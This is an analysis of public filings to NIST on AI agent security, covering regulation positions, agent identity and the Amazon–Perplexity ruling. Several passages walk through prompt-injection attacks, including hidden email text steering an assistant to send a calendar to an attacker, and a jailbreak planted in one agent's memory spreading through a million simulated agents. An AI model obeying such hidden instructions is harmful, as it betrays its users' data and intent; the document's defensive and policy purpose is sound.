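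This is close to Anthropic's advice to ask how much damage a compromised agent could do. The two filers disagree more about what government should require than about engineering, and even that disagreement is smaller than it looks. Anthropic opposed technical mandates but suggested that government could, "where appropriate", build measurement expectations into regulatory frameworks. It might therefore accept a rule requiring developers to measure resistance to prompt injection, but not one dictating how they achieve it.

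The computing research bodies CRA and CCC wanted developers to build security in from the start, an approach known as security by design. Greenstadt and colleagues wrote that security routinely comes "a distant second" to what an application can do. They asked NIST to find incentives for industry to change this, but did not name any.

Their request on human oversight was more specific. They accepted that NIST "cannot mandate adoption" and asked it to define "human-in-the-loop" as a set of testable practices for coding agents. A company would name a code owner and a security reviewer, require approval of the agent's contributions, record what the agent changed, and use set criteria to judge whether the oversight was adequate. An auditor could check whether the named reviewer had approved a change more easily than they could check a general promise of human oversight.

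### Trusting an agent's judgment

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the think tank CNAS, identifies trust as the core challenge. An organisation trusts ordinary software to carry out instructions, but it also has to trust an agent's judgment about what to do. Developers can't fully specify that judgment in advance or trace a bad decision to a line of code. Repairs are also hard to confirm, because a retrained agent might refuse the malicious instruction that fooled it before but still obey a reworded version.

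The think tank described designs that depend less on the model's judgment. In its example, an assistant has to read an email from Bob and reply that the user will attend a meeting:

1. One model plans the steps before the system opens the email: read it, write the reply, send the reply to Bob. The system turns this plan into fixed code.
2. A second model carries out the steps. Hidden text in the email tells it to send the reply, along with the user's calendar, to an attacker.
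3. The hidden text can't change the order of the steps. But the second model has to find Bob's address in the email, and the text can trick it into supplying the attacker's address instead.
4. A further safeguard, called CaMeL, records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before a sensitive action. The attacker's address is not on the user's approved contact list, so fixed code blocks the message.

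Hayum and colleagues acknowledged that someone has to write the policy and that most users won't, so they wanted developers and organisations to supply safe defaults. They also noted that a false sentence in a summary may not break any rule that software can check, so a person would have to review it.

They were also wary of letting an agent decide when to ask for approval. This put them closer to Mallah, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's filing, than to Anthropic, which relies more on the model to flag its own uncertainty. They wrote that an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three for approval creates "merely an illusion of oversight". Whether that is true depends on the other 47 actions, which could all be harmless searches. They proposed a list of actions that always need authorisation, which would deal with this better than requiring approval for a larger share of actions.

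### Failures that spread between agents

Greenstadt and colleagues warned of cascading failures, in which one compromised agent poisons the decisions of others "within hours". They gave no source for the timing. Hayum and colleagues cited an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who put a jailbreak in the memory of one agent in a simulated network of a million. The agents interacted in random pairs, and the jailbreak reached all of them in 27 to 31 rounds.

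If every compromised agent converted a new partner in each round, the number of compromised agents would double each time and pass a million after 20 rounds. The jailbreak therefore spread almost as fast as it could among agents that interact in pairs. But CNAS noted in its filing that real deployments are less uniform. A company's invoice agent might exchange messages with only two others, so the experiment shows that a jailbreak can spread this way, but not how fast it would spread in a business.

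The research bodies asked for new techniques to detect cascades quickly, and CNAS wanted CAISI to stress-test networks of agents. Both requests are compatible with Anthropic's view that it is too early to prescribe designs for such networks.

### Access to cyber capabilities and reports of near misses

In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a technology-policy think tank, made two proposals that differ from most of the others. The first concerns who may use an AI system's most powerful cyber capabilities. Developers already restrict access to some of these, but the foundation described their programmes as "ad hoc", with unclear criteria and approvals that don't carry over to other providers. It wanted CAISI to develop a standard credential for users who are traceable, have relevant expertise and maintain internal controls.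 A hospital's security team, for example, could then prove its status once and use the credential with several developers.

Such a credential could be harder for independent researchers to get than for large organisations, because some of them might struggle to show that they have internal controls. FDD, by contrast, wanted the government to draw on thousands of independent researchers through bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

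The second proposal was to oversee agents while they run and to use a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses. Near misses would include blocked attempts and prompt injections that the company contained. Suppose a company records 1,000 injection attempts one year, of which 30 succeed, and 3,000 the next, of which 45 succeed. Reports of incidents alone would show a 50% rise in successful attacks. Reports that included blocked attempts would also show that the success rate had halved, from 3% to 1.5%. They would still omit attempts the company never detected.

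The Foundation for American Innovation also suggested a "risk budget" to limit an agent's total exposure over a long task. As a hypothetical example, an agent might start with 100 points and use one for each file it reads and 20 for each email it sends to an outside address. After reading 60 files and sending two such emails, it would run out and have to stop for review, even though each step was permitted. The main difficulty would be choosing the point values.

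Siskind and colleagues wanted the cybersecurity agency CISA to launch a centre for sharing information about AI incidents. In the meantime, they proposed that existing industry centres add mandatory reporting categories for agents. Companies generally join these centres by choice, so the categories would apply only to members.

CNAS asked CAISI to explore voluntary guidelines under which companies would keep metadata and records of agents' behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days. This could lose AI companies business, because some providers promise enterprise customers "zero data retention", meaning they store no inputs or outputs. The proposal would protect the content of those exchanges, but a customer who wanted no records at all might still object.

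According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Partnership on AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) agree with the data company Splunk that standards for logging agents' actions are underdeveloped. Like Amazon and Microsoft, CSET also asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks. The Partnership on AI and CSET filings are numbers 0462 and 0335 in the docket.

The Integrity Institute is a professional body for people who work on safety at online platforms. Its *Response to CAISI Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* is a one-sentence notice that members had commented. The notice does not include their positions, so any entry in the table below would have to be based on the comment filed in the docket.

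### The requests side by side

| Request | Companies and industry bodies | Academics | Think tanks and campaign groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding minimums | Anthropic: no technical mandates | Greenstadt and colleagues: testable guidance instead | Siskind and colleagues: yes, for federal systems |
| Outside testing | Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum: more evaluation work by CAISI | Princeton University: standard reliability tests | Siskind and colleagues: required for federal systems |
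| Incident reporting | Anthropic: sharing of incident data | Greenstadt and colleagues: no specific request | Mallah: mandatory above a threshold; Foundation for American Innovation: a standard format |
| Disclosure | Anthropic: more published research on how people use agents | Greenstadt and colleagues: records of an agent's changes and limitations | Siskind and colleagues and Mallah: lists of an agent's components |
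| Research funding | Frontier Model Forum: resistance to prompt injection | Greenstadt and colleagues: guardrails that withstand attackers | Siskind and colleagues: a fuller catalogue of attacks on AI |

In the table, only FDD and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding requirements. The trade associations wanted voluntary guidance, and CNAS and the computing research bodies, though independent of them, also mostly asked NIST for research, standards and guidance. Independence from industry is therefore a poor predictor of whether a filer wants mandates, though the type of filer better predicts how much proof it wants from companies. FDD, for example, would require tests when an agency first authorises an agent and again after significant changes to the agent.

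### What the AI Agent Index found

Researchers also sent NIST evidence about what developers disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025.

The team started with 95 candidates that AI research tools had suggested. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, suited to general tasks and able to act with limited supervision. It also needed a sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows.

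The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from websites, documentation, papers and demonstrations, and ran no tests of their own. A second person reviewed every entry, and developers had four weeks to send corrections. About 23% replied, but the researchers received substantive comments for only four of the 30 agents.

| Public information at the end of 2025 | Agents out of 30 | Share |
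|---|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 | 83% |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 | 77% |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 | 10% |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 | 30% |
| Documented sandboxing or similar isolation | 9 | 30% |
| A bug bounty or a way to report flaws | 18 | 60% |

These are shares of agents, not developers. OpenAI and Google each have several products in the Index, so the share of developers that disclosed safety testing could be different. Staufer and colleagues mark most gaps as "None found", which means they found no public information, so a company could have run extensive tests and kept the results private.

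The paper gives two different figures for how many agents have their own system cards, which are documents describing a system's tests and risks. The figure is four in the main findings, which list the agents by name, but two in the case study of ChatGPT Agent. The online Index would be the place to check before citing either number.

The researchers concluded that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". Their data support the first claim, at least for buyers who want to compare agents' safety, but can't show whether a legal requirement would produce useful test results or long documents that reveal little. The Index leaves out smaller agents and products made for a single field, and developers may have published more since 2025.

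### Checking filers' claims against the Index

Anthropic told NIST that CAISI had tested several Claude releases before launch under a voluntary agreement. The Index likewise lists Claude as one of the three agents with documented third-party testing. Claude Code is also the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, though publishing this information doesn't show that the agent performed well.

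Anthropic's description of the threat fits the evidence less well. It called the threats that developers must prepare for "largely theoretical today" and based its list of them on research rather than observed incidents. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including Claude Code, though some of these may have been demonstrations by researchers rather than criminal attacks.

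FDD's filing has a clearer example of real attacks. It cites the security firm Koi, which found 824 malicious add-ons, nearly 8% of the roughly 10,700 in ClawHub, a public marketplace for agent skills. The title of the cited post gives 341, so 824 probably comes from a later count. Either number is hard to reconcile with the description "largely theoretical".

Outsiders can sometimes check little of what a company says about its agents, as with Perplexity's filing. In it, Li and colleagues based their advice on the company's experience of running agents for "millions of users and thousands of enterprises". Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or documented sandboxing for Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, although the company had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers had found several ways to hijack Comet,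 including through instructions on a web page.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Perplexity also told NIST that agents need at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. The Index can't show whether Comet had such a layer, but at the end of 2025 a buyer could not have confirmed from Perplexity's public documents that it did.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote that "many frontier AI developers" were already developing new defences against prompt injection. That may be true of its members, but the Index reports such defences for only seven of the 30 agents. NIST shouldn't assume the forum's statement describes the wider market.

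Ten of the agents in the Index provide detailed traces of what they did, so Greenstadt and colleagues went too far in writing that a way to audit an agent's actions "does not currently exist". However, a trace may not be enough for an audit if the operator can edit it, and CNAS asked for records that nobody can alter.

Think tanks can repeat errors too. Hayum and colleagues cited the 90% success rate of adaptive attacks as if it applied to all 12 defences in the original study, although it applied only to most of them.

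### Funders and interests outside industry

CRA has both industry and academic members, and the National Science Foundation funds CCC. Greenstadt and colleagues asked NIST for "significant research support" and warned against constraining academic researchers too much too early. They also criticised a university system's plan for "AI Risk Officers" who would approve AI research in advance. Their objections may be sound, since few people have the expertise for the role, but they work in the field that would benefit from the funding and lighter rules.

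Their warning that industry could exploit the public with "opaque black-box systems" carries more weight because it could displease some of CRA's own members. However, the filing states that its opinions are the authors' own and may not reflect the views of their institutions or the foundation.

CNAS publishes a list of its donors each year and states that it keeps sole editorial control. A reader could compare that list with the companies in the docket before counting the think tank's support as independent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute states that its comments don't represent the views of any donor, but that statement doesn't identify the donors. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, although its partners now include civil-society groups.

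The AI Agent Index also had outside support. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, paid stipends to two of its nine authors. This could have influenced which questions they asked, but readers can check the counts more easily than an opinion because the team archived the web pages it used.

### Who is missing

NIST asked for views from "industry, academia, and the security community". TPI's index lists no trade union or consumer-advocacy group. The closest to a consumer representative is probably the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law.

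The index omits several known commenters, including the Integrity Institute, so it can't show that no union or consumer group commented. Confirming that would require checking the full list of posted comments. Searching the list for the names of organisations could miss people who commented alone, who may have included nurses or warehouse workers. Searching for words such as "worker", "patient" and "tenant" would help to find them.

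In the filings discussed here, workers appear mainly as a security resource. Greenstadt and colleagues warned against replacing programmers with AI, but their concern was that companies would lose people who understand the code. A union might have asked about jobs, workplace surveillance or who takes the blame when an employee approves an agent's mistake.

People who deal with an agent they did not choose are harder still to find in the docket, partly because they may not know they have dealt with one. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Business platforms generally leave that disclosure to their customers. A tenant whose rental application an agent wrongly rejected might therefore blame the landlord's staff, and would have little reason to answer a request for comment about AI agents.

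## How positions on agent identity line up with business models

A landlord, bank or online shop that deals with someone else's agent needs to know who is acting, for whom and within what limits. Many filers suggested to NIST how this could be established, and several of the proposals resemble the filers' own products. A federal appeals court considered part of this question in 2026, after Amazon tried to keep another company's shopping agent out of its customers' accounts.

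### How a person delegates authority to an agent

Suppose Maria asks her employer's assistant agent to book a flight to Denver for no more than $600. The assistant passes the job to a second, specialised booking agent, which calls an airline.

1. Maria logs in to her employer's identity system and authorises the assistant. The system issues a token, which is a signed digital record containing Maria's name, the assistant's name, the permitted task, the $600 limit and an expiry time.
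2. The assistant exchanges its token for a narrower one for the booking agent. The new token covers only flights to Denver and expires in five minutes.
3. The booking agent sends its request and its token to the airline.
4. The airline checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits, then accepts or refuses the booking.

Much of this could use OAuth, the standard that already lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

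The signature proves that the employer's system issued the token and that nobody has altered it. But anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so the signature doesn't prove that the booking agent sent it. An OAuth extension called DPoP addresses this by requiring the sender to prove that it holds a private key tied to the token.

None of these checks can prove that Maria wants this particular flight. If hidden text on a travel site leads the assistant to pick a $590 flight on the wrong day, the token is still valid and the airline accepts the booking.

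### Where the chain breaks

If Maria gives the assistant her password, the chain breaks at the first step, because the airline's records will show only her. Members of the OpenID Foundation subgroup had seen private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' logins to research acquisitions, and insurers' AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters.

Separate credentials don't solve the problem if each agent identifies only itself to the next. The subgroup wrote that a service at the end of a longer chain may be told only that "Agent D" is making a request. OAuth's method for exchanging tokens can carry a list of earlier agents, but services may use that list only as background information when deciding on access. Engineers are developing "transaction tokens" to carry the original authorisation through the whole chain.

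Permissions can also accumulate as agents hand tasks to each other. If the assistant can read email and the booking agent can make payments, an attacker who impersonates both can do both. The subgroup therefore wanted every handover to reduce what the next agent may do.

OAuth also assumes that one person grants access. The subgroup asked whose permissions should apply when an agent works for a chat channel with twelve members. If only eleven of them are allowed to open a salary file, an agent limited to the permissions all twelve share could not open it. An agent with their combined permissions could open the file and show it to the twelfth member.

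### What the OpenID Foundation asked NIST to do

The subgroup's main recommendation was to give agents their own credentials, linked to the person or organisation they act for. It asked NIST to say plainly that people should not share credentials with agents, so that companies could cite the guidance when they reject products that depend on sharing.

The subgroup also wanted most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. Its members had found tokens that lasted four months, which a thief could use for about 35,000 times as long as a five-minute token. The subgroup called for an end to API keys, which are fixed codes that give software access to a service. It named OpenAI and Anthropic among the AI providers that still required them in March 2026.

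An airline in another country may have no reason to trust the system that issued Maria's token. For such cases, the subgroup proposed a "trust fabric", in which recognised authorities publish signed lists of issuers, tools and keys that others can check automatically. It suggested OpenID Federation, the foundation's own standard, as one way to build this.

The OpenID Foundation is a non-profit, but wider use of its standards would increase its influence and help companies that already support them. According to its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026), the subgroup's chair is also a product director at Semperis, which sells identity-security software. The filing's evidence from unnamed organisations shows that credential sharing happens, but the filing doesn't count how common it is, so the evidence doesn't show that it is the most pressing threat.

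The subgroup pointed to cable modems and Windows devices as proof that a trust fabric can work at scale. In both cases, a few organisations decide which devices or software to trust. No organisation has that role for agents, and any that took it on could exclude competitors.

### NIST's concept paper and the responses

NIST began separate work on agent identity while the RFI was still open. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) described a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products. NIST took comments on the paper from 5 February to 2 April.

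Their questions covered much of Maria's example, including how an agent proves its authority and how to link its actions to a person's approval. They also asked how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether a user may see the combined result when an agent draws on several sources, as in Anthropic's example of the inferred salaries.

Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or write software. They left out "external agents from untrusted sources". The project could therefore help Maria's employer control its assistant, but it would not help an airline decide how to treat an unknown agent.

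The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has released a summary of them through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post based partly on the comments, acknowledges that consumers' agents are harder to manage because companies have little control over their identities.

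Some respondents proposed designs close to their own work:

- SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) came from a company that builds digital credentials and identity wallets. In a blog post about the comments, SpruceID offered to work on demonstration projects.
- Project Navi, a small company, proposed its own "IronClaw" architecture, which keeps an untrusted agent separate from the software that approves and runs its actions.
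- astral100 (2026), in *Re*, asked NIST to look beyond companies to agents on open networks, and recommended identifiers that no central body controls.

Vendors had a commercial reason to respond. If the NCCoE uses a company's product in a published example, other organisations can copy the design and buy the product. But vendors also know which designs are practical, so this motive is not a reason to ignore their technical points.

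### Proposals that resemble products

Wallsten and Oh Lam describe agent identity as a separate debate within the docket. The table below relies on their roundup for what Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare told NIST.

| Filer | Relevant business | Position on identity | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta | Login and access management | Agents should be "first-class digital identities" | Companies manage agents as well as staff through Okta |
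| Twilio | Messaging and customer verification | "Agentic identity" | More demand for verification |
| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | An "Agent Name Service" tied to domains | Agents' owners need domain names |
| Cloudflare | Security and delivery of websites | Cryptographic proof of permissions and of where data came from | Websites use Cloudflare to check agents |
| Anthropic | AI models and agents | Agents should identify themselves, but intermediaries should not control access | Its agents can reach more websites |

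The link between filing and product is easiest to document for Okta. Its white paper *Securing AI agents before they scale beyond control*, "drawn from" its NIST submission, is on a page that also offers a free product trial. When Okta (2026) launched a login product for agents in August, it promised customers a "first-class identity model for AI agents", which is close to the wording of its filing.

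The roundup gives only a two-word phrase for Twilio, which is too little to show that the company asked NIST for something it sells. Twilio's filing, docket number 0357, would show whether it did.

GoDaddy's proposal is practical because domain names already work worldwide and most companies have one. But a domain shows only who controls a name. Criminals can register domains too, and a domain would not show the airline that Maria had authorised anything.

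Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever design NIST chooses could become a barrier to entry, because other companies would have to build products that fit it. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues listed six standards and protocols they might use, including OpenID Connect, which the OpenID Foundation maintains, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation. GoDaddy's name service, OpenID Federation and Cloudflare's signing scheme were not on the list, but NIST had not rejected them. It published the paper a month before the RFI closed and invited other suggestions.

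### Claims that hold whoever makes them

Anyone can check the case for giving agents separate credentials without trusting Okta. A shared login hides who acted, and NIST, which has no product to sell, reached the same conclusion. The case for short-lived tokens is equally easy to check, because a stolen token stops working when it expires.

Filers with different interests also agree that a service should be able to recognise an agent. The Better Identity Coalition wanted services to distinguish between people, authorised agents and malicious bots, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of its comments. The coalition noted that most bot detection blocks automation without checking whether a person has authorised it. Anthropic makes agents that these tools can block, and it also wanted website owners to be able to recognise agents.

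Claims that one product or type of control is essential need more scrutiny. An Okta executive said that identity, access and authorisation controls are "the only control" customers have over an agent that misbehaves. That is wrong if customers also have a sandbox, limits on outgoing traffic or a way to undo the agent's actions. Identity controls also would not stop an agent with valid credentials from obeying a hidden instruction. The OpenID Foundation was more careful, and told NIST that its own federation standard "does not address prompt injection".

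The filings don't show which identity scheme would work best. Finding out would require testing several schemes on the same cases, including a stolen token, a chain of four agents, and a user who withdraws permission halfway through a task.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, that barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. A court soon put the order on hold, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned it on 4 August.

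Amazon called Perplexity's AI assistant "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026). It argued that an agent does much more than a browser that passively displays pages, and pointed out that Perplexity itself had compared the assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity replied that its agent acts no differently from a person using a browser, and compared the agent to Safari filling in an address at checkout.

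Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Comet browser runs on the shopper's computer and loads Amazon's pages itself. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. Because of this design, the judges concluded that the shopper, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was only a tool. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

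A court might rule differently on an agent that visited Amazon from its developer's servers. The ruling therefore gives developers a legal reason to run agents on users' machines. The OpenID Foundation warned that employers often have little control over agents that run there.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling was narrower than Rijo's subheading, which states that "no statute" lets retailers bar agent traffic. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as limiting their decision to "access" under the hacking law and to the facts before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon might now bring claims against the shoppers.

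Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling returned the case to the district court, where Amazon can keep pursuing its claims without the injunction.

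Each company's legal position suits its business. Perplexity needs no separate permission from Amazon if its agent counts as the user it acts for, but Amazon can turn the agent away if it counts as a separate visitor. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon may well have that motive, but it could also have a genuine security concern, since researchers found several ways to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser in 2025.

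The ruling on who was accessing Amazon doesn't conflict with the advice to give agents their own credentials. A court can treat the shopper as the person who accesses the site while the site's records show that the shopper used an agent. The judges did not settle whether Comet should have to identify itself.

### Whether blocking agents encourages them to hide

Anthropic told NIST that developers should identify their agents to websites, and that website owners should decide how agents may use their content. But it warned that if identification mainly helps "infrastructure intermediaries" block or charge agents by default, developers who identify their agents will be worse off than those who don't, and will have a reason to hide them.

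Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It released its browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, first to about 1,000 subscribers and then to all paying users. The agent is less useful when sites block it, and fees make it more expensive to run.

Anthropic named no intermediary, but Cloudflare fits the description. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites and has proposed Web Bot Auth, a system in which an agent's operator signs each request with a private key and the website checks the signature. The signature identifies the operator, but doesn't by itself show which user sent the agent or what that user allowed. Cloudflare's *Web-Bot-Auth BoF*, a set of slides for an internet standards meeting, lists blocking particular traffic and making it simple to pay for content, among other uses.

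The incentive Anthropic describes is real, but it also depends on how often websites detect hidden agents. In the invented figures below, a hidden agent completes its task unless the website detects it.

| Identified agents let in | Hidden agents detected | Tasks completed if identified | Tasks completed if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

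In the second row, websites block more identified agents than in the first, and hiding becomes the better strategy, as Anthropic predicted. In the third row, better detection makes identification worthwhile again, even though websites block as many identified agents as in the second. Penalties for hiding could have the same effect. Anthropic gave NIST no data on how many developers hide their agents or why.

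These figures are also the same whether an intermediary or the website's owner blocks the agent. Amazon objected to Comet on its own behalf, and in its original 2025 complaint it accused Perplexity of disguising the agent's activity as ordinary use of Google's Chrome browser. The argument about concealment therefore applies equally to the owners' decisions that Anthropic says it respects. Anthropic needs a separate reason to object to intermediaries, which is that they may act without the owner's consent or for their own profit.

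One could reply that an owner can delegate the decision. A small shop owner without time to assess hundreds of agents may pay Cloudflare to do it, just as Maria delegates her booking. Anthropic accepts a similar arrangement for its own users. It reviews the outside services in its connector directory, and told NIST that "curation by trusted parties" keeps an open system safe. But its users can also add services that are not in the directory.

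Website owners could have the same freedom if they could see an intermediary's default rules and easily change them. Anthropic's objection is much weaker when an owner has chosen to block agents, or receives the fees agents pay, than when a default setting blocks agents without the owner's knowledge.

Competition between intermediaries would help too. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) supports signed requests but argues that Cloudflare's design makes the company the "arbiter" and protects its business. The website that published this critique now promotes its own verification service. Still, the concern is easy to test by checking whether a website can verify an agent's signature without Cloudflare and whether an agent that Cloudflare rejects can register elsewhere.

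## Testing a filing for self-interest

Most of the companies discussed so far, including Cloudflare, asked NIST for something that would help their business, so a reader learns little from finding a motive. The five questions below help a reader judge how strong the motive is and how much of the argument depends on trusting the filer. The questions apply to each request separately, because one filing can contain both a sales pitch and sound engineering advice.

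| Question | Where to look | How the answer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay? | Costs to the filer, its customers, its competitors and outsiders | A request that would cost the filer money is better evidence of what it believes |
| Who would sell more? | Product pages, and member lists for associations | A close match with a product calls for more checking |
| Can an outsider check the evidence? | Footnotes, published tests, open code | If so, the motive matters much less |
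| Does the filer admit anything against its interest? | Passages about its own products | A failure rate for a named product counts for more than a general admission |
| Does it act the same way elsewhere? | Lobbying reports, draft bills, terms of service, default settings | A conflict weakens general assurances more than technical claims |

The main error is treating a motive as a refutation, because a self-interested claim can still be true. For example, a company that sells backup software might tell NIST that agents sometimes delete the wrong files. It would have a reason to say this even if agents never did. But anyone can give an agent a folder of test files and count what is missing afterwards. Once someone has done this, the company's motive no longer matters. Trusting a filer because it sells nothing is also a mistake. The computing research bodies had no agent to sell, yet they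 overstated the lack of ways to audit agents.

A filing's requests are harder to settle than its factual claims. The test files could show that agents delete things, but not that federal agencies should have to buy backup software. Whether they should depends on the alternatives and on who should bear the losses, so the filer's interest still matters even when its facts are right.

### Trade associations and voluntary guidance

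Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Competitive Enterprise Institute among nine groups that urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary. It doesn't belong there, because it is a think tank rather than a trade association and its three-page filing contains no such request. Besides the antitrust protection described earlier, the institute asked NIST to champion regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Developers would gain a legally safer way to experiment, and regulators would pay for the supervision. The institute cited other people's arguments for sandboxes but no results from one.

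The roundup correctly describes what the other groups asked for. CCIA wanted voluntary, consensus-based standards, and new laws only where existing law leaves a demonstrable gap. TechNet wanted guidelines that define results instead of "prescriptive mandates". The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

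The motive is strong for TechNet and CCIA, whose members develop and deploy agents. A company that ignores voluntary guidance saves the cost of following it, while customers and outsiders bear part of any resulting loss.

Neither association gave much evidence that an outsider could check. TechNet warned that early mandates could "freeze security approaches in place", but it named no mandate that had done so, and its filing has no footnotes. CCIA's filing has 28 footnotes, but the ones supporting its case against new rules mostly cite CCIA's own publications.

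The claim is still plausible, and better evidence for it exists outside the filings. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords every few months. Staff chose weaker, more predictable passwords as a result, and in 2017 NIST advised against routine changes. Organisations whose contracts or regulators required the changes could not simply follow the new advice. A detailed rule about agents could go out of date in the same way, and probably faster.

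Both associations also made requests that could hurt some of their members. They want federal agencies to consider vendors' security records when buying software, and to spread purchases across several vendors. A member with a poor record, or one that dominates government sales, would lose business. This suggests that the associations object more to regulation than to other kinds of pressure on companies.

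TechNet was less consistent about rules for other companies. It opposed prescriptive mandates for developers, but wrote that if agents have to identify themselves, "protections" should stop intermediaries from blocking them by default or charging them fees. Those protections would be rules for intermediaries. They might be justified, but TechNet can't defend them with a general argument against early rules.

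The banks' position is more informative because their interests are mixed. A bank that buys an agent can lose money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to want strict rules for vendors. The banking groups still asked for flexible guidance, which is some evidence that fixed designs would be hard to use in practice. But banks also deploy agents, so strict rules could bind them as well as their suppliers.

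CCIA has made similar arguments in other proceedings. This is little evidence that the arguments are correct, because an association whose interests stay the same would keep making them either way.

### What the aviation analogy supports

TechNet and CCIA both offered aviation regulation as a model. TechNet described a move from "one-size-fits-all waivers" to rules that scale with risk, though it didn't say which rules it meant. CCIA linked to a July 2025 announcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about light-sport aircraft, a class of small recreational planes.

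A performance-based rule states the required result and leaves the method open. The FAA's rules for small aeroplanes, which it rewrote in 2017, work roughly like this:

1. The regulation states what the aircraft must do, such as give the pilot a clear warning before it stalls.
2. The manufacturer proposes a way to show that its design complies, often using a standard that industry helped to write.
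3. The FAA decides whether to accept that method.
4. If the design doesn't comply, the FAA doesn't certify it.

Manufacturers have much freedom in the second step, but they cannot opt out of the requirement. The analogy therefore mixes two separate choices, which the table shows for agents.

| | Fixed method | Fixed result, open method |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | NIST recommends running agents in virtual machines | NIST recommends that an agent's code never reach another customer's data |
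| **Binding** | A law requires virtual machines | A law requires the same result, and developers choose how to achieve it |

Aviation belongs in the bottom right cell. The example supports the associations' preference for open methods. It doesn't support voluntary compliance, because TechNet's account of aviation refers to "regulators" and "rules".

TechNet could fairly defend its request to NIST by pointing out that NIST isn't a regulator and can offer only guidance. NIST could define the results and leave another agency to enforce them. But TechNet also warned policymakers in general against early mandates, and aviation is a poor example for that argument.

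Performance-based rules also need a reliable measure of performance. Engineers can measure the speed at which a plane stalls, but testers have no agreed way to measure resistance to prompt injection. TechNet, which prefers performance-based rules, called evaluation "one of the most important and underdeveloped areas" of agent security and asked NIST to support the research those rules depend on. Until testers agree on a measure, an auditor would find it easier to check a few fixed methods, such as separate credentials for each agent, than a general requirement to resist attacks.

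In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used aviation to argue for binding rules. He wrote that the most advanced AI models, like planes, should have to pass technical tests, and that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. His proposal covers catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, not agent security in general, but it includes binding rules, the part of aviation regulation that TechNet and CCIA left out.

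### Anthropic's requests to NIST

Three of Anthropic's positions in its March filing would help its business. The first concerns who should write standards.

Anthropic asked NIST to recognise that industry-led groups such as the Agentic AI Foundation can produce credible standards faster than traditional standards bodies can. The foundation governs the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect agents to outside tools. If MCP became the accepted standard, Anthropic would avoid the cost of rebuilding its products around a competitor's design.

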